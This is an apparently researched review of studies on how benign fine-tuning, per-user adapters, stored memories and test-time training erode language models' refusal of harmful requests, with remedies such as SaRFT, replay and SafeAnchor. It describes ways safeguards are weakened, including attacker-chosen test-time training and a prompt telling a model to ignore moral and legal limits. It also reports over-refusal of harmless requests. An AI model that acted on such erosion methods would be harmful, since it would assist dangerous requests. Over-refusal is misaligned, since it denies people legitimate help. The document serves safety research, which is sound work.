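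The same pattern appears among the requests to a single model. On a scale where the original model's average harmless request is 0 and its average harmful request is 1, the harmful requests that a model answered had a median position of 0.39 at the end of the template, compared with 0.62 for those it refused. At the end of the request, the ones it answered were still at 0.95. Most of these requests were not borderline to begin with, since the original model's scores poorly predicted which ones would be answered. A low score does not guarantee that a model will comply, though. One request, about growing antibiotic-resistant bacteria at home, fell from 0.97 to 0.30 in Llama-3.1-8B, and the model still advised against it.

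### How far the probe result can be trusted

Any fine-tuning changes the activations at the end of the template, just before the answer, so we would expect probes to lose some separation there. To measure this loss, Cao and colleagues trained another set of probes to tell long requests from short ones. At that position, these probes kept 0.58 of their separation in models whose refusal had weakened and 0.72 in the others. The harm probes kept 0.38 and 0.87 respectively, so they tracked refusal much more closely.

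The near-perfect result at the end of the request is partly due to the test data, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections and differ in more than harm. On requests from new sources, the original models' AUROC was 0.83 to 0.96. The fine-tuned models whose refusal had weakened kept a median of 0.84 of the separation between harmful and harmless requests at the end of the request, and 0.46 at the end of the template. The loss is still larger at the end of the template, but it is not strictly true that nothing changes at the end of the request.

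The probes also can't show that the shift before the answer causes the compliance. Guo and colleagues tried to establish a cause by copying activations from a safety-trained Llama-3.1-8B into its fine-tuned version at the position where the answer begins. Copying the final layer's activations restored 96.9 percent of the original preference for refusal words over compliance words. This is limited evidence of a cause, because those activations almost directly determine the next word, so copying them would restore most of the original behavior in any case.

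Their repair experiments are more convincing. Ten examples of refusal were enough to bring harmful compliance back to zero after full fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, and 50 were enough after 5,000. A model that had lost the distinction between harmful and harmless requests would probably need more than that to relearn it. Scores on general knowledge and reading tests mostly held up, but those tests wouldn't show whether the model had started to refuse harmless requests. Making the model begin its replies with "I'm sorry" also cut harmful compliance sharply, but this is weak evidence about what the model has retained, since Qi, Panda and colleagues got much the same effect from a base model that had never had safety training.

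*DataShield* (2026) studied the training data and similarly concluded that benign fine-tuning makes a model more compliant in general but leaves its ability to recognize harm intact. Together, the evidence counts against the explanation that models forget the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. If they retain it, a provider might also use probes to monitor for harmful requests.

The study doesn't establish what happens in models that reason at length before they answer. Cao and colleagues switched off reasoning in the Qwen3 models that offer it. They also tested a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which complied with 44 percent of the harmful requests before any fine-tuning. After training on the instruction datasets, it almost stopped reasoning. They left it out of the main results because its answers before and after training were no longer comparable.

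### Harm that rises and then falls

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues report less alarming results in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (June 2026). They argue that researchers should choose training settings the way customers do, by how well the model learns its task. They trained LoRA adapters for two Llama and two Qwen3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using Alpaca, GSM8K and three sets of questions with checkable answers: Science10k (science problems with worked reasoning), ARC (multiple-choice school science) and BoolQ (true-or-false questions about a passage). They tried four adapter configurations for each combination of model and dataset and trained for five epochs.

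After every epoch, the models answered 1,840 unsafe questions from four collections. The main judge was Llama Guard 3, Meta's model for detecting unsafe content. The answers generally became more harmful in the first two epochs and less harmful after that. The table gives the share of unsafe answers for the adapters with the highest task accuracy, which usually came from the last epoch.

| Model | Before | GSM8K | Science10k | ARC | BoolQ |
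|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4% | 11.2% | 10.8% | 10.7% | 17.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1% | 6.9% | 3.6% | 6.5% | 7.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0% | 8.5% | 14.2% | 48.7% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.8% | 7.0% | 5.7% | 35.8% | 7.1% |

Both 8B models mostly ended about as safe as they started, and Qwen3-4B, which was quite unsafe at first, usually became safer. The two high figures for ARC are obvious exceptions, but they are misleading. ARC teaches a model to answer with a single letter, and some models then did so for every question, including the unsafe ones. Llama Guard rated many of these letters as unsafe. It also gave an unsafe rating to a model trained on BoolQ that replied "FALSE" to a request for help with destroying the evidence of a murder. These ratings reflected a lost ability to answer properly rather than a loss of safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring the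 coherence of answers alongside their safety, so that such cases stand out.

Even when answers were coherent, the results depended on the questions and the judge. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B was much less harmful than before on one set of questions and more harmful on another. A second judge, which assesses only whether an answer complies with the request, generally gave the Alpaca adapters higher rates than Llama Guard did. For Llama-3.2-1B, the two judges' scores often moved in opposite directions. Between the first and fifth epochs, compliance rose while harmfulness fell.

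### What could explain the conflict

Much of the disagreement with Cao and colleagues disappears when the comparison is limited to similar datasets. Vishnubhotla and colleagues report the return to the starting level in their analysis of the four datasets with checkable answers. These are narrow tasks, which mostly did little harm in the larger study too. Both studies fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, and their results roughly agree. Cao and colleagues found almost no change in either model, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues found changes of less than two points.

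The results for Alpaca are harder to reconcile. In the study by Cao and colleagues, fine-tuning on it brought Llama-3.1-8B to at least 34 percent harmful compliance. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harm from the same model declined over the epochs, and whether it ended above or below its starting level depended on the questions.

Training length may explain part of this. Cao and colleagues stopped after 1,600 examples, about an eighth of one epoch of the 12,750-example Alpaca set that Vishnubhotla and colleagues used. In their smaller study, Vishnubhotla and colleagues found more harm early in training than late. If Cao and colleagues had trained their adapters for longer, refusals might have partly recovered.

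Other long runs give this idea only weak support. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful compliance after fine-tuning on Alpaca fell from 31.8 percent at one epoch to 23.0 percent at five, still four times the original rate. Fraser and colleagues saw no decline in two open-weight models over five epochs. But they used a tenth of Vishnubhotla and colleagues' learning rate and made about 1,100 updates instead of 4,000, so their models may never have reached the point where harm falls. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) found that harm peaked at 50 to 100 examples and then declined. However, those examples were picked for the damage they do, so adding more meant adding less damaging ones.

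The judge probably matters as well. Cao and colleagues told their judges to count any substantive attempt to fulfill the request, even a partial one with disclaimers. Llama Guard rates whether the answer is unsafe, a stricter test. Their two judges agreed on 98.7 percent of the answers from the adapters of the seven dense models, but both had the same instructions, so their agreement doesn't show how a different definition of harm would have changed the figures.

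The choice of judge may explain most of the difference between the two studies' results for the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B. Fraser and colleagues found that its compliance stayed high or rose over five epochs of fine-tuning on Alpaca. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found a rise when they used the same kind of judge, and found a fall only with Llama Guard. Small models often comply without giving anything harmful. When Llama-3.2-1B was asked for insults to use at a family dinner, it produced a dull remark about the economy, which the judge counted as compliance.

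A difference in LoRA's scaling factor α/r could also have contributed. Cao and colleagues used 2 and Vishnubhotla and colleagues used 1, at the same learning rate, and the larger factor may have moved the models further with each update. Neither study varied the factor separately. A direct test would be to continue the Alpaca runs of Cao and colleagues for several epochs and score every stage with both kinds of judge.

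Until someone does that, the early figures are more relevant to many per-user adapters, because one person's data rarely include thousands of examples. Training for five epochs on 300 e-mails takes about 95 updates at the batch size of 16 that Vishnubhotla and colleagues used. In the experiment by Cao and colleagues, the adapters that ended with weakened refusal had already gained a median of 18 points in harmful compliance by the 50th update.

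## Adapters trained for one character or one person

Alpaca and Dolly contain general instructions, with answers in no particular person's voice. A per-user adapter learns from one person, and people differ, so some adapters could weaken refusals far more than the average adapter does. The largest experiment on this variation used fictional and historical characters instead of users.

### Ninety-five characters

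Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct 95 times, each time to speak as one character from RoleBench, a role-play dataset. The characters include the physicist Stephen Hawking and Freddy Krueger, the murderer in the *Nightmare on Elm Street* films. The training examples are general instructions answered in the character's voice and questions about the character's life.

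The original model refused 98.46 percent of the AdvBench instructions, and the 95 character models refused 74.78 percent on average. The character models varied widely, and those of more villainous characters tended to refuse less. Krueger's model refused only 23.5 percent of harmful requests, and the model of Gaston from Disney's *Beauty and the Beast* refused 44.7 percent. Hawking's refused 88.9 percent, and a diplomatic Queen Catherine's refused 94 percent. The link with villainy is less certain than the variation, because the researchers sorted characters into good and bad by their own judgment and concede that some labels may be wrong.

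Zhao and colleagues don't say whether they used LoRA or full fine-tuning for the 95 models or for the single-character figures, but they used both methods on ten of the characters, with three models. The table shows the average refusal rates on AdvBench, with and without a remedy they propose.

| Model | Original | Full fine-tuning | Full, with remedy | LoRA | LoRA, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
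| Llama-3-8B | 98.5% | 76.4% | 92.5% | 87.8% | 97.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.0% | 88.2% | 98.2% | 89.9% | 98.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99.4% | 93.1% | 96.1% | 85.0% | 98.3% |

The 95 models were probably full fine-tunes, because their average is close to the full fine-tuning result for Llama-3. Llama-3 lost about 11 points with LoRA, compared with 22 with full fine-tuning. Its resistance to jailbreak prompts also fell much less with LoRA, from 78.8 to 73.3 percent, than with full fine-tuning, which reduced it to 46.1 percent. But Gemma-2 lost more refusals with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. These adapters had rank 32 and changed only two kinds of matrix per block, while most public adapters change all seven.

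The refusal rate is a crude measure of safety for character models because GPT-4o judged only whether an answer explicitly rejected the question. When asked what would happen if the user gave their mother bleach to drink, the original Llama-3 warned of burns and possible death, while the Gaston model joked that "no one drinks like Gaston." Neither answer is an explicit refusal, although the first is safe and the second is not. The refusal rates therefore don't measure how much harmful compliance rose.

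The ranking of characters also may not hold for other methods. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) gave 24 personalities to Llama-3.1-8B in two ways, through the system prompt and by steering its activations, and the order from safest to least safe reversed between the two methods. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models with a persona at first followed more harmful requests than models without one, but moved back toward the ordinary level as the conversation went on. There is no obvious reason to expect the same recovery with an adapter, because the server applies the adapter at every token.

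### Holding risky examples close to the original model

The remedy, called SaRFT, first looks for training examples that are risky for the particular character. It runs the original model with two different system prompts. One describes the character, and the other adds instructions to ignore moral and legal limits. For each training request x and answer y, the method computes two scores:

s_role = log [π_role(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

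s_unsafe = log [π_unsafe(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π_ref is the probability of the answer under the original model with no system prompt, and π_role and π_unsafe are its probabilities under the character prompt and the unsafe prompt. SaRFT flags the answer if s_unsafe is larger than s_role. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.01 without a prompt, 0.02 with the character prompt and 0.03 with the unsafe one. Then s_role is 0.69 and s_unsafe is 1.10, so SaRFT flags it. Because π_ref cancels out of the comparison, SaRFT flags every answer that is more likely under the unsafe prompt than under the character prompt.

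The model still trains on the flagged examples, but with a penalty for moving away from its original behavior on them:

L = L_CE + λ L_KL

L_CE is the ordinary training loss over all examples. L_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and original models' output probabilities on the flagged examples. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the researchers chose it separately for each character.

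SaRFT flagged about 41 percent of Gaston's examples and 40 percent of Krueger's, compared with 20 percent of Hawking's. The researchers read the flagged examples and found that Gaston's were more abrasive and exaggerated than the rest, while Hawking's were less in character. The method therefore restricts the adapter on a larger share of the data for the two villains than for Hawking.

With LoRA, the remedy brought all three models back to within about two points of their original refusal rates on AdvBench, but they improved 14 to 20 percent less at role-playing than with ordinary LoRA training. The remedy may also have made the models refuse more harmless requests that sound dangerous, since the tests didn't include any.

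The selection of examples matters less than one might expect from the name "role-adaptive". In the full fine-tuning of Llama-3, applying the penalty to a random set of examples of the same size raised refusal from 76.4 to 87.3 percent, about two thirds of the gain from the full method. A provider that trains customers' adapters itself could therefore get much of the benefit by keeping the adapted model close to the original on any sizable part of the training data.

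### The personalization tax

People's preferences are another source of personal data. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, studied reward models, which developers use to turn such preferences into a training signal. A reward model doesn't chat. It reads a request x and an answer y and returns a number r(x, y), and it learns from pairs of answers in which a person preferred one to the other. The probability that the person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ is modeled as

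P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If a refusal scores 1.0 and a harmful answer 0.2, the predicted probability that someone prefers the refusal is 0.69. If training on one user's tastes lowers the refusal's score to 0.1, the probability falls to 0.48 and the harmful answer now ranks first.

Dong and colleagues took an existing reward model that was good at picking the better of two answers and trained a separate rank-16 LoRA adapter on it for each user. They then measured the accuracy of the adapted models on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with a known better answer. They call any loss of accuracy a "personalization tax".

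The researchers used three datasets. In Personal-LLM, eight existing reward models stand in for users. P-SOUPS has simulated users with opposite tastes in style, detail and level of expertise. Only TL;DR has preferences from real people, five annotators who compared summaries of Reddit posts. The table also includes a model trained on all the users' preferences together.

| Dataset | Safety, original | Safety, one model for all | Safety, one per user | Reasoning, original | Reasoning, one model for all | Reasoning, one per user |
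|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal-LLM | 92% | 83% | 88% | 84% | 75% | 83% |
| P-SOUPS | 92% | 70% | 82% | 84% | 58% | 77% |
| TL;DR | 92% | 87% | 93% | 84% | 83% | 84% |

The individual models lost 4 and 10 points of safety accuracy on the two synthetic datasets and none on TL;DR. Reasoning performance followed the same pattern. However, the model trained for all users lost more safety accuracy than the individual models on every dataset, so the name "personalization tax" is somewhat misleading. Further training on these preferences caused the losses, and training a separate model for each person reduced them, perhaps because one user's preferences contradict each other less than a group's.

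The TL;DR experiment can't show that real preferences are safer than simulated ones. The five annotators mostly agreed with one another, and the individual models predicted their choices no better than the original model had. Training taught these models almost nothing about their users, so it had little opportunity to erode anything they had learned before.

A less accurate reward model also would not necessarily make a chat model stop refusing. If a service uses the reward model to choose among several drafts, a bad ranking does no harm when every draft is a refusal. The service might instead train the chat model to earn higher rewards, but developers usually add a penalty for departing from the original model, and few of the training requests may be harmful. A reward model that more often ranks the harmful answer first makes both uses riskier, but Dong and colleagues didn't train a chat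 model with theirs, so the size of the effect on refusal is unknown.

### What real per-user adapters learn from

Research on adapters for individuals mostly follows a method called OPPU, from *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024). OPPU trains a private adapter for each user on that user's past records, which come from LaMP, a public benchmark with seven tasks. In one task, a record is a product review with the person's star rating. In other tasks, a record pairs a film description with the person's tag for it, an article with the headline its author wrote, or a plain sentence with the person's tweet.

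The LaMP histories come from real people, but each user appears in only one task, as the OPPU paper acknowledges. A private assistant's log would instead mix work e-mail, health questions and family arguments.

The developer first trains an adapter for the task on many users' records and merges it into the model, then trains the per-user adapter on top of the merged model. Refusal could disappear in the first stage, before any training on the user's own data, and comparing only the original and final models wouldn't show which stage was responsible.

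The overlap between users' adapters is not due to chance, since random directions captured less than 1 percent of the update energy. Sui and colleagues used this overlap to replace private adapters with LINEUP, a bank of 32 shared components. For each request, LINEUP picks four components based on the request and the user's history, and adds a correction controlled by eight numbers per user. It did better than private adapters on all twelve measures and reduced storage for 1,024 users from 8.6 GB to about 151 MB.

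Sui and colleagues suggest that separate shared parts could make such a design easier to audit. A provider would have 32 components to examine instead of a thousand adapters. But two components that are harmless alone might weaken refusal together, and there are 35,960 ways to choose four components out of 32, before counting their different weights. A faulty component would also affect every user whose requests select it.

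Training can even take place on the user's own phone. Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*, trained rank-8 adapters for a three-billion-parameter model on an iPhone 17 Pro. Training on a history of 405 product reviews took 1.7 hours and used 47 percent of a battery charge. Training on film-tagging histories, which had a median of 36 records, took a median of three minutes.

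The adapters learned something specific to their users, at least on film tagging. Across 100 users, the phone-trained adapters raised accuracy from 36.6 to 48.6 percent, about as much as adapters trained on a server. In the server version, an adapter trained on someone else's history added only 1.2 points. Most of the benefit went to the heaviest users. The eight with at least 100 records gained 17 points on average, while shorter histories brought gains of 0 to 4 points. If adapters that learn more also lose more of the model's refusal behavior, which nobody has tested, heavy users would also have the least safe adapters.

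Geyko and colleagues note that today's phones ship with the same model weights for every user, so training a personal adapter on the phone is still a prospect. Its main attraction is privacy, since neither the user's history nor anything computed from it has to leave the device. But that also means the provider can't filter the training data or test the finished adapter on its own servers, so the phone would have to run the safety test.

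### The missing measurement

A search of the preprint server arXiv in December 2026 found no study that measured refusal across adapters trained on real individuals' histories. This is the central gap in the evidence on per-user adapters. The character models come closest, but characters like Freddy Krueger don't represent typical users. The phone and LaMP experiments tested their adapters only on task performance.

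This may be partly because Sui and colleagues used Llama-2-7B, which lacks the safety training of Llama-2-7B-Chat and so had hardly any refusal behavior for their adapters to remove.

The existing results are mixed. Most LaMP tasks resemble the narrow datasets with which Cao and colleagues mostly found little change in refusal. But an adapter that learns a person's writing style trains on answers unlike the model's own, and answers of that kind caused most of the damage in the experiment by Fraser and colleagues. An adapter for star ratings may be fairly safe and one for drafting e-mail less so, but this is only a guess.

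The measurement would be inexpensive. Researchers could start from a safety-trained chat model, train adapters on the LaMP histories of 100 people, and give every adapter the 288 harmful requests that Cao and colleagues used. That is 28,800 answers, fewer than the roughly 39,700 in their study. Training each adapter a second time on a different person's history, as Geyko and colleagues did for accuracy, would show whether the loss of safety depends on whose records the adapter learned from. The spread across adapters would matter as much as the average, because a provider is responsible for its worst adapters too.

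Private chat logs would make a more realistic test but are hard to share. Dong and colleagues mention collections of Reddit and Twitter posts that their owners can't release for privacy reasons. Companies that already train per-user adapters could run the test on their own data.

Refusal tests don't measure other kinds of safety. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that fine-tuning on harmless data can damage a model's ability to judge when to share personal information, even while its scores on standard safety tests stay high. The data that caused this included personal records and emotional-support conversations, the kind of material a personal assistant would learn from.

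### Personal memory weakens refusal too

Many services personalize a model without training it, by storing notes from earlier conversations and inserting the relevant ones into the prompt. The weights stay as the developer tested them, but the model can still become less likely to refuse harmful requests.

*When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested five memory systems with five language models. The systems received ten personas' conversation histories about ordinary things such as work, hobbies and plans. The models then responded to harmful requests from eight categories, with and without three retrieved memories in the prompt.

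| Model | Harmful compliance without memory | With memory, range over five systems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5–29.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8–29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9–24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0–22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4–30.9% |

Compliance rose in all 25 combinations. The researchers attribute this to "intent legitimation," in which a true and innocent fact about the user makes a harmful request look reasonable. For example, one persona, Audrey, likes hiking, and a model with her memories treated a dangerous request about fire as a question about campfires.

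A further experiment supports this explanation. The researchers added conversations on a single theme, such as money worries or loneliness, and left the harmful requests unchanged. With GPT-4o, compliance rose mainly in the categories related to the added theme and stayed level or fell elsewhere. If the length of the prompts had caused the increase, it should have been more even across categories.

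The effect also varied by persona. On harmful requests reworded to suit each persona, the increase was largest for Deborah, who had lost people close to her and relied on the assistant for emotional support. It was slight for Evan, whose conversations were mostly about daily routine. Nobody knows whether adapters trained on histories like these would differ in the same way.

A practical advantage of memory over an adapter is that people and programs can read it. Guo, Guo and colleagues used this in a simple countermeasure. Before answering, the system looks for memories that might excuse the request and adds a reminder not to use them that way. With GPT-4o-mini, harmful compliance fell from about 29 to about 19 percent in two of the memory systems, and from 30 to 24 percent in a third. The third system's score on questions about past conversations also fell, from 30 to 24.

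Guo, Guo and colleagues take the improvement as evidence that intent legitimation is the main cause of the problem. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, because two of the systems ended up below the 23 percent that GPT-4o-mini reached with no memory. The reminder must therefore have made the model more cautious in general, as well as canceling some of the memories' effect. The histories were also partly synthetic, and each harmful request was sent on its own instead of coming up in a conversation.

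For a service with per-user adapters, the result means that a safety test is incomplete unless it includes the user's memories. Geyko and colleagues got their best task scores by combining a trained adapter with retrieved records, so real services have good reason to use both. The safety losses from the adapter and the memories might add up or overlap, but neither the character experiment nor the memory experiment tested the two together.

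### The case for bounded personalization

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues against giving everyone the same model, though doing so could avoid these problems. Training on averaged preferences serves an "average user" who may not exist, and it fits people with several minority preferences especially poorly. The annotators behind current models are also disproportionately Western, educated and English-speaking. Gârbacea proposes "bounded personalization", in which a model adapts to its user within safety limits that are the same for everyone.

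The limits on personalization depend on who bears the consequences. Tone, length, format and level of expertise mainly affect the user, so a model may adapt them freely. Personalization on sensitive topics or for vulnerable users needs safeguards, such as letting people see and correct what the system has learned about them. The standards for factual accuracy, safety-critical information and content that could hurt the user or others must be the same for everyone.

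One objection is that billions of different models would be impossible to audit or hold to a common standard. Gârbacea replies that a system can vary its style and still keep fixed commitments on safety. This is persuasive as a statement about what services should do, since a customer who wants short answers in Portuguese doesn't need a model that also helps with fraud.

Somebody still has to set the universal limits, and Gârbacea argues that no way of combining people's preferences is neutral, which applies to the limits too. The proposed solution is an open process whose results people can contest, similar to how legal systems make rules for citizens who disagree. This seems workable for serious harms, on which most people agree, and harder for the sensitive topics in the middle.

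It is technically harder to adapt a model's style without affecting its safety. Gârbacea recommends LoRA as a way to adapt a model to each user while preserving what it already knows, but the paper contains no experiments. The character models show that the weights don't separate style from safety by default. Their training data taught a way of talking, which is supposed to be freely adaptable, but their refusal rates still fell. In Gaston's joke about bleach, the tone itself makes the answer unsafe.

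SaRFT gives some evidence that training can enforce the boundary. Its version of Gaston stayed in character, calling the bleach question "a pretty ridiculous idea", and warned that drinking bleach is extremely dangerous. But SaRFT adds a penalty that the rest of the training can outweigh. After full fine-tuning with SaRFT, Llama-3 still refused six points less often than the original model. A limit that is universal in Gârbacea's sense would have to hold for every user's adapter, including the one trained on the most difficult history.

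## Adapters that keep learning: updates at each prompt and over successive tasks

In the experiments described so far, researchers trained an adapter once and then tested it. A service could instead retrain a user's adapter whenever new records arrive, and some methods change the weights for every prompt. Either way, the weights change after the provider has tested them.

### Training on the prompt before answering

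In test-time training, a system trains the model for a few steps after it receives a prompt and before it answers. The training data may be the prompt itself or a few related examples. After the answer, the system discards the changes to the weights. Researchers developed the technique to improve performance on unfamiliar or difficult problems, such as abstract reasoning puzzles. When the training uses LoRA, the system in effect makes a new adapter for each answer.

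Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, tested whether test-time training weakens refusal even when nobody supplies harmful training data. In their simplest setting, the model trains only on the user's prompt x, by reducing the usual loss, −log p(x). The loss includes no answer, so the model isn't trained on an example of compliance.

The researchers gave seven chat models 50 harmful requests from AdvBench. Each model answered every request ten times, and the table shows the share of requests that received at least one harmful answer. All the figures are for LoRA.

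| Model | No training | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8% | 26% | 12% | 10% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2% | 38% | 16% | 4% | 14% |
| Gemma 7B | 10% | 6% | 8% | 8% | 4% |
| Llama3 8B | 2% | 0% | 22% | 22% | 2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 16% | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Llama3 70B | 4% | 4% | 6% | 4% | 8% |
| Average | 4% | 13% | 10% | 7% | 6% |

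Antonelli and colleagues report an average rise from 4 to 17 percent. That result uses the most harmful number of steps for each model, so it is close to a worst case. When every model was given the same number of steps, the average was between 6 and 13 percent and was lowest after ten steps.

Most of the small models changed considerably, although Gemma 7B didn't get worse. The two large models changed little. Llama3 70B went from complying with two of 50 harmful requests to at most four, and Qwen3 32B never complied with more than one. The researchers took the training settings for these two from smaller models instead of tuning them, so other settings might do more damage. They also tried the method through Tinker, a commercial fine-tuning service, where neither Qwen3 8B nor the much larger GPT-OSS 120B gave any harmful answers after five or ten steps on the prompt alone.

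Rare failures show up more often when each prompt is scored by the worst of ten answers. A model that complies 2 percent of the time has about an 18 percent chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰) of complying at least once in ten independent tries. Counted per answer, average harmful compliance rose from 1 to 8 percent, again with the most harmful number of steps for each model. When an attacker could also choose the training data, the average rate of complying at least once in ten tries exceeded 90 percent.

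Training on one short text can also ruin a model's answers. The model may produce gibberish, repeat the prompt, or agree to help and then write nothing of substance. Antonelli and colleagues tested how a judge model rates such degenerate answers by adding 50 of them to 300 answers that people had already labeled. The judge rated all 50 as harmful, and its accuracy fell from 91 to 78 percent. They therefore warn that standard judges can overstate harm by up to 13 points. The error in a given experiment depends on how common degenerate answers are, and they made up a seventh of the answers in this test.

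Their correction uses a second language model to check whether an answer has real content. An answer counts as harmful only if it passes this check and the judge rates it unsafe. The check raised accuracy on the combined set to 92 percent. All the rates above include the correction.

### Do losses add up over successive tasks?

A persistent adapter is never reset, so each round of training starts from the weights left by the previous one. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA on medical questions, then legal reasoning, then programming, using 5,000 examples for each. The model's safety score fell from 91.4 to 78.3 after the first task, 61.5 after the second and 43.6 after the third. It fell further to 32.7 after training on finance and 24.9 after science. The order of the first three tasks made little difference, with scores after all three between 40.5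 and 44.9.

These figures overstate the loss of refusal because the score averages three measures: refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness, and freedom from social bias. Losing refusal completely would lower the score by at most 33 points, so the 48-point fall over three tasks must also include less truthful or more biased answers.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, measured harmful compliance separately. They trained rank-16 adapters to complete Python code, summarize German news articles and answer science questions. They tested all six possible task orders, merging each adapter into the model before training the next. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B, which complied with 5.8 percent of 240 harmful requests at the start.

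| Order of tasks | After first | After second | After third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, summaries, science | 30.4% | 30.4% | 43.3% |
| Science, summaries, code | 10.4% | 22.1% | 19.6% |
| Summaries, code, science | 28.7% | 30.4% | 52.1% |
| Code, science, summaries | 30.4% | 34.6% | 33.8% |
| Summaries, science, code | 28.7% | 38.8% | 24.6% |
| Science, code, summaries | 10.4% | 22.1% | 27.9% |

All six sequences ended well above the starting level, but on average the first task raised harmful compliance more than the next two combined. Averaged over the task orders, harmful compliance rose from 6 percent to 23, 30 and 34 percent after the first, second and third tasks. Mistral-7B started much higher, at 52 percent, and went to 64, 71 and 69 percent.

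The effect of a task also depended on what came before it. Science questions raised Llama's harmful compliance by about 5 points when they came first, and by 13 and 22 points in the two orders where they came last. Code raised compliance by 25 points when it was the first task but lowered compliance whenever it was the last, in Mistral as well as Llama. The researchers don't explain this reversal. Because order matters, a provider can't measure the safety loss from each kind of data separately and add up the results.

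### Mixing in old safety examples

The standard remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes examples of the behavior to preserve into the new training data. Even a few examples can greatly reduce it. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) did their own safety training on Llama-2-7B, then trained an adapter on 5,000 examples, of which 90 percent were math problems and 10 percent were harmful. The model then complied with 76.7 percent of harmful requests. Replaying 50 safety examples during adapter training lowered that rate to 3.5 percent, and replaying 250 lowered it to 2.3 percent. With replay, accuracy on math problems fell from 22.4 percent to between 20.4 and 21.8 percent.

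This was a single round of training, and the replayed examples came from the same collection as the model's original safety training, which probably made its behavior easier to preserve. Adding 250 safety examples also raised the model's refusal rate on harmless requests that sounded dangerous from 1.3 percent to 14.4 percent.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested replay over successive tasks and separated two ways of doing it. For each task they added the same 500 examples to the 5,000 new ones: 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests with helpful answers. The training loss was

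L = L_task + β L_answers + α L_match

L_task is the ordinary loss on the new task. L_answers is the same loss on the 500 stored answers, so it trains the model to give those answers. L_match keeps the new model close to the original, like the penalty in SaRFT. It is the mean squared difference between the two models' raw output scores on the same 500 examples. Setting α or β to zero removes one of the last two terms.

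The next table gives averages over three task orders. The last two columns show over-refusal on two sets of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. OR-Bench-hard is the more difficult set.

| Model | Replay | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal, OR-Bench-hard | Over-refusal, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | before fine-tuning | 52.1% | 13.0% | 4.8% |
| Mistral-7B | none | 69.6% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
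| Mistral-7B | stored answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 28.0% |
| Mistral-7B | matching the original | 46.7% | 18.1% | 7.9% |
| Mistral-7B | both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 17.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | before fine-tuning | 5.8% | 72.4% | 4.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | none | 38.3% | 11.1% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | stored answers | 1.2% | 77.2% | 24.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | matching the original | 4.9% | 74.9% | 4.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | both | 1.4% | 72.3% | 10.5% |

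Training on the stored answers nearly eliminated harmful compliance, but the models also refused many more harmless requests. Matching the original model kept both rates close to where they began. Matching is probably the better choice for a provider that has tested its shared model and accepts how it behaves, because it preserves that behavior. But it can't fix a model that was unsafe to begin with, and Mistral still complied with nearly half of the harmful requests.

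Neither method lowered scores on the new tasks by much. Mistral's code-completion score, for example, was between 53.2 and 54.1 with or without replay. Task scores therefore don't show the main drawback, over-refusal. More harmless examples may reduce it. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, Mistral's refusal rate on the difficult harmless requests was 11 to 15 points lower, but its compliance rate on harmful requests was 1 to 6 points higher. The researchers tried this in only two task orders, with both replay signals on.

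Guo, Wu and Yiu had less success with simple mixing. They made safety examples 10 percent of each task's data, but their composite score still fell to 64.8 after three tasks and 50.9 after five. The score may partly explain the difference, since practice at refusing wouldn't necessarily make a model more truthful or less biased. They also drew their safety examples from a different collection.

The proposed method, SafeAnchor, restricts the training itself. It uses 500 safety examples to find the directions in the adapter's parameters that most affect safe behavior, then removes most of each task update that lies along those directions. If the safety direction were the first of two axes and the task called for an update of (3, 4), a version that removed the whole safety component would apply only (0, 4). After every task, the system measures the refusal rate on 200 harmful requests. If the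 refusal rate has dropped below 95 percent of its original value, the system trains for another 200 steps on a mixture of safety and task data.

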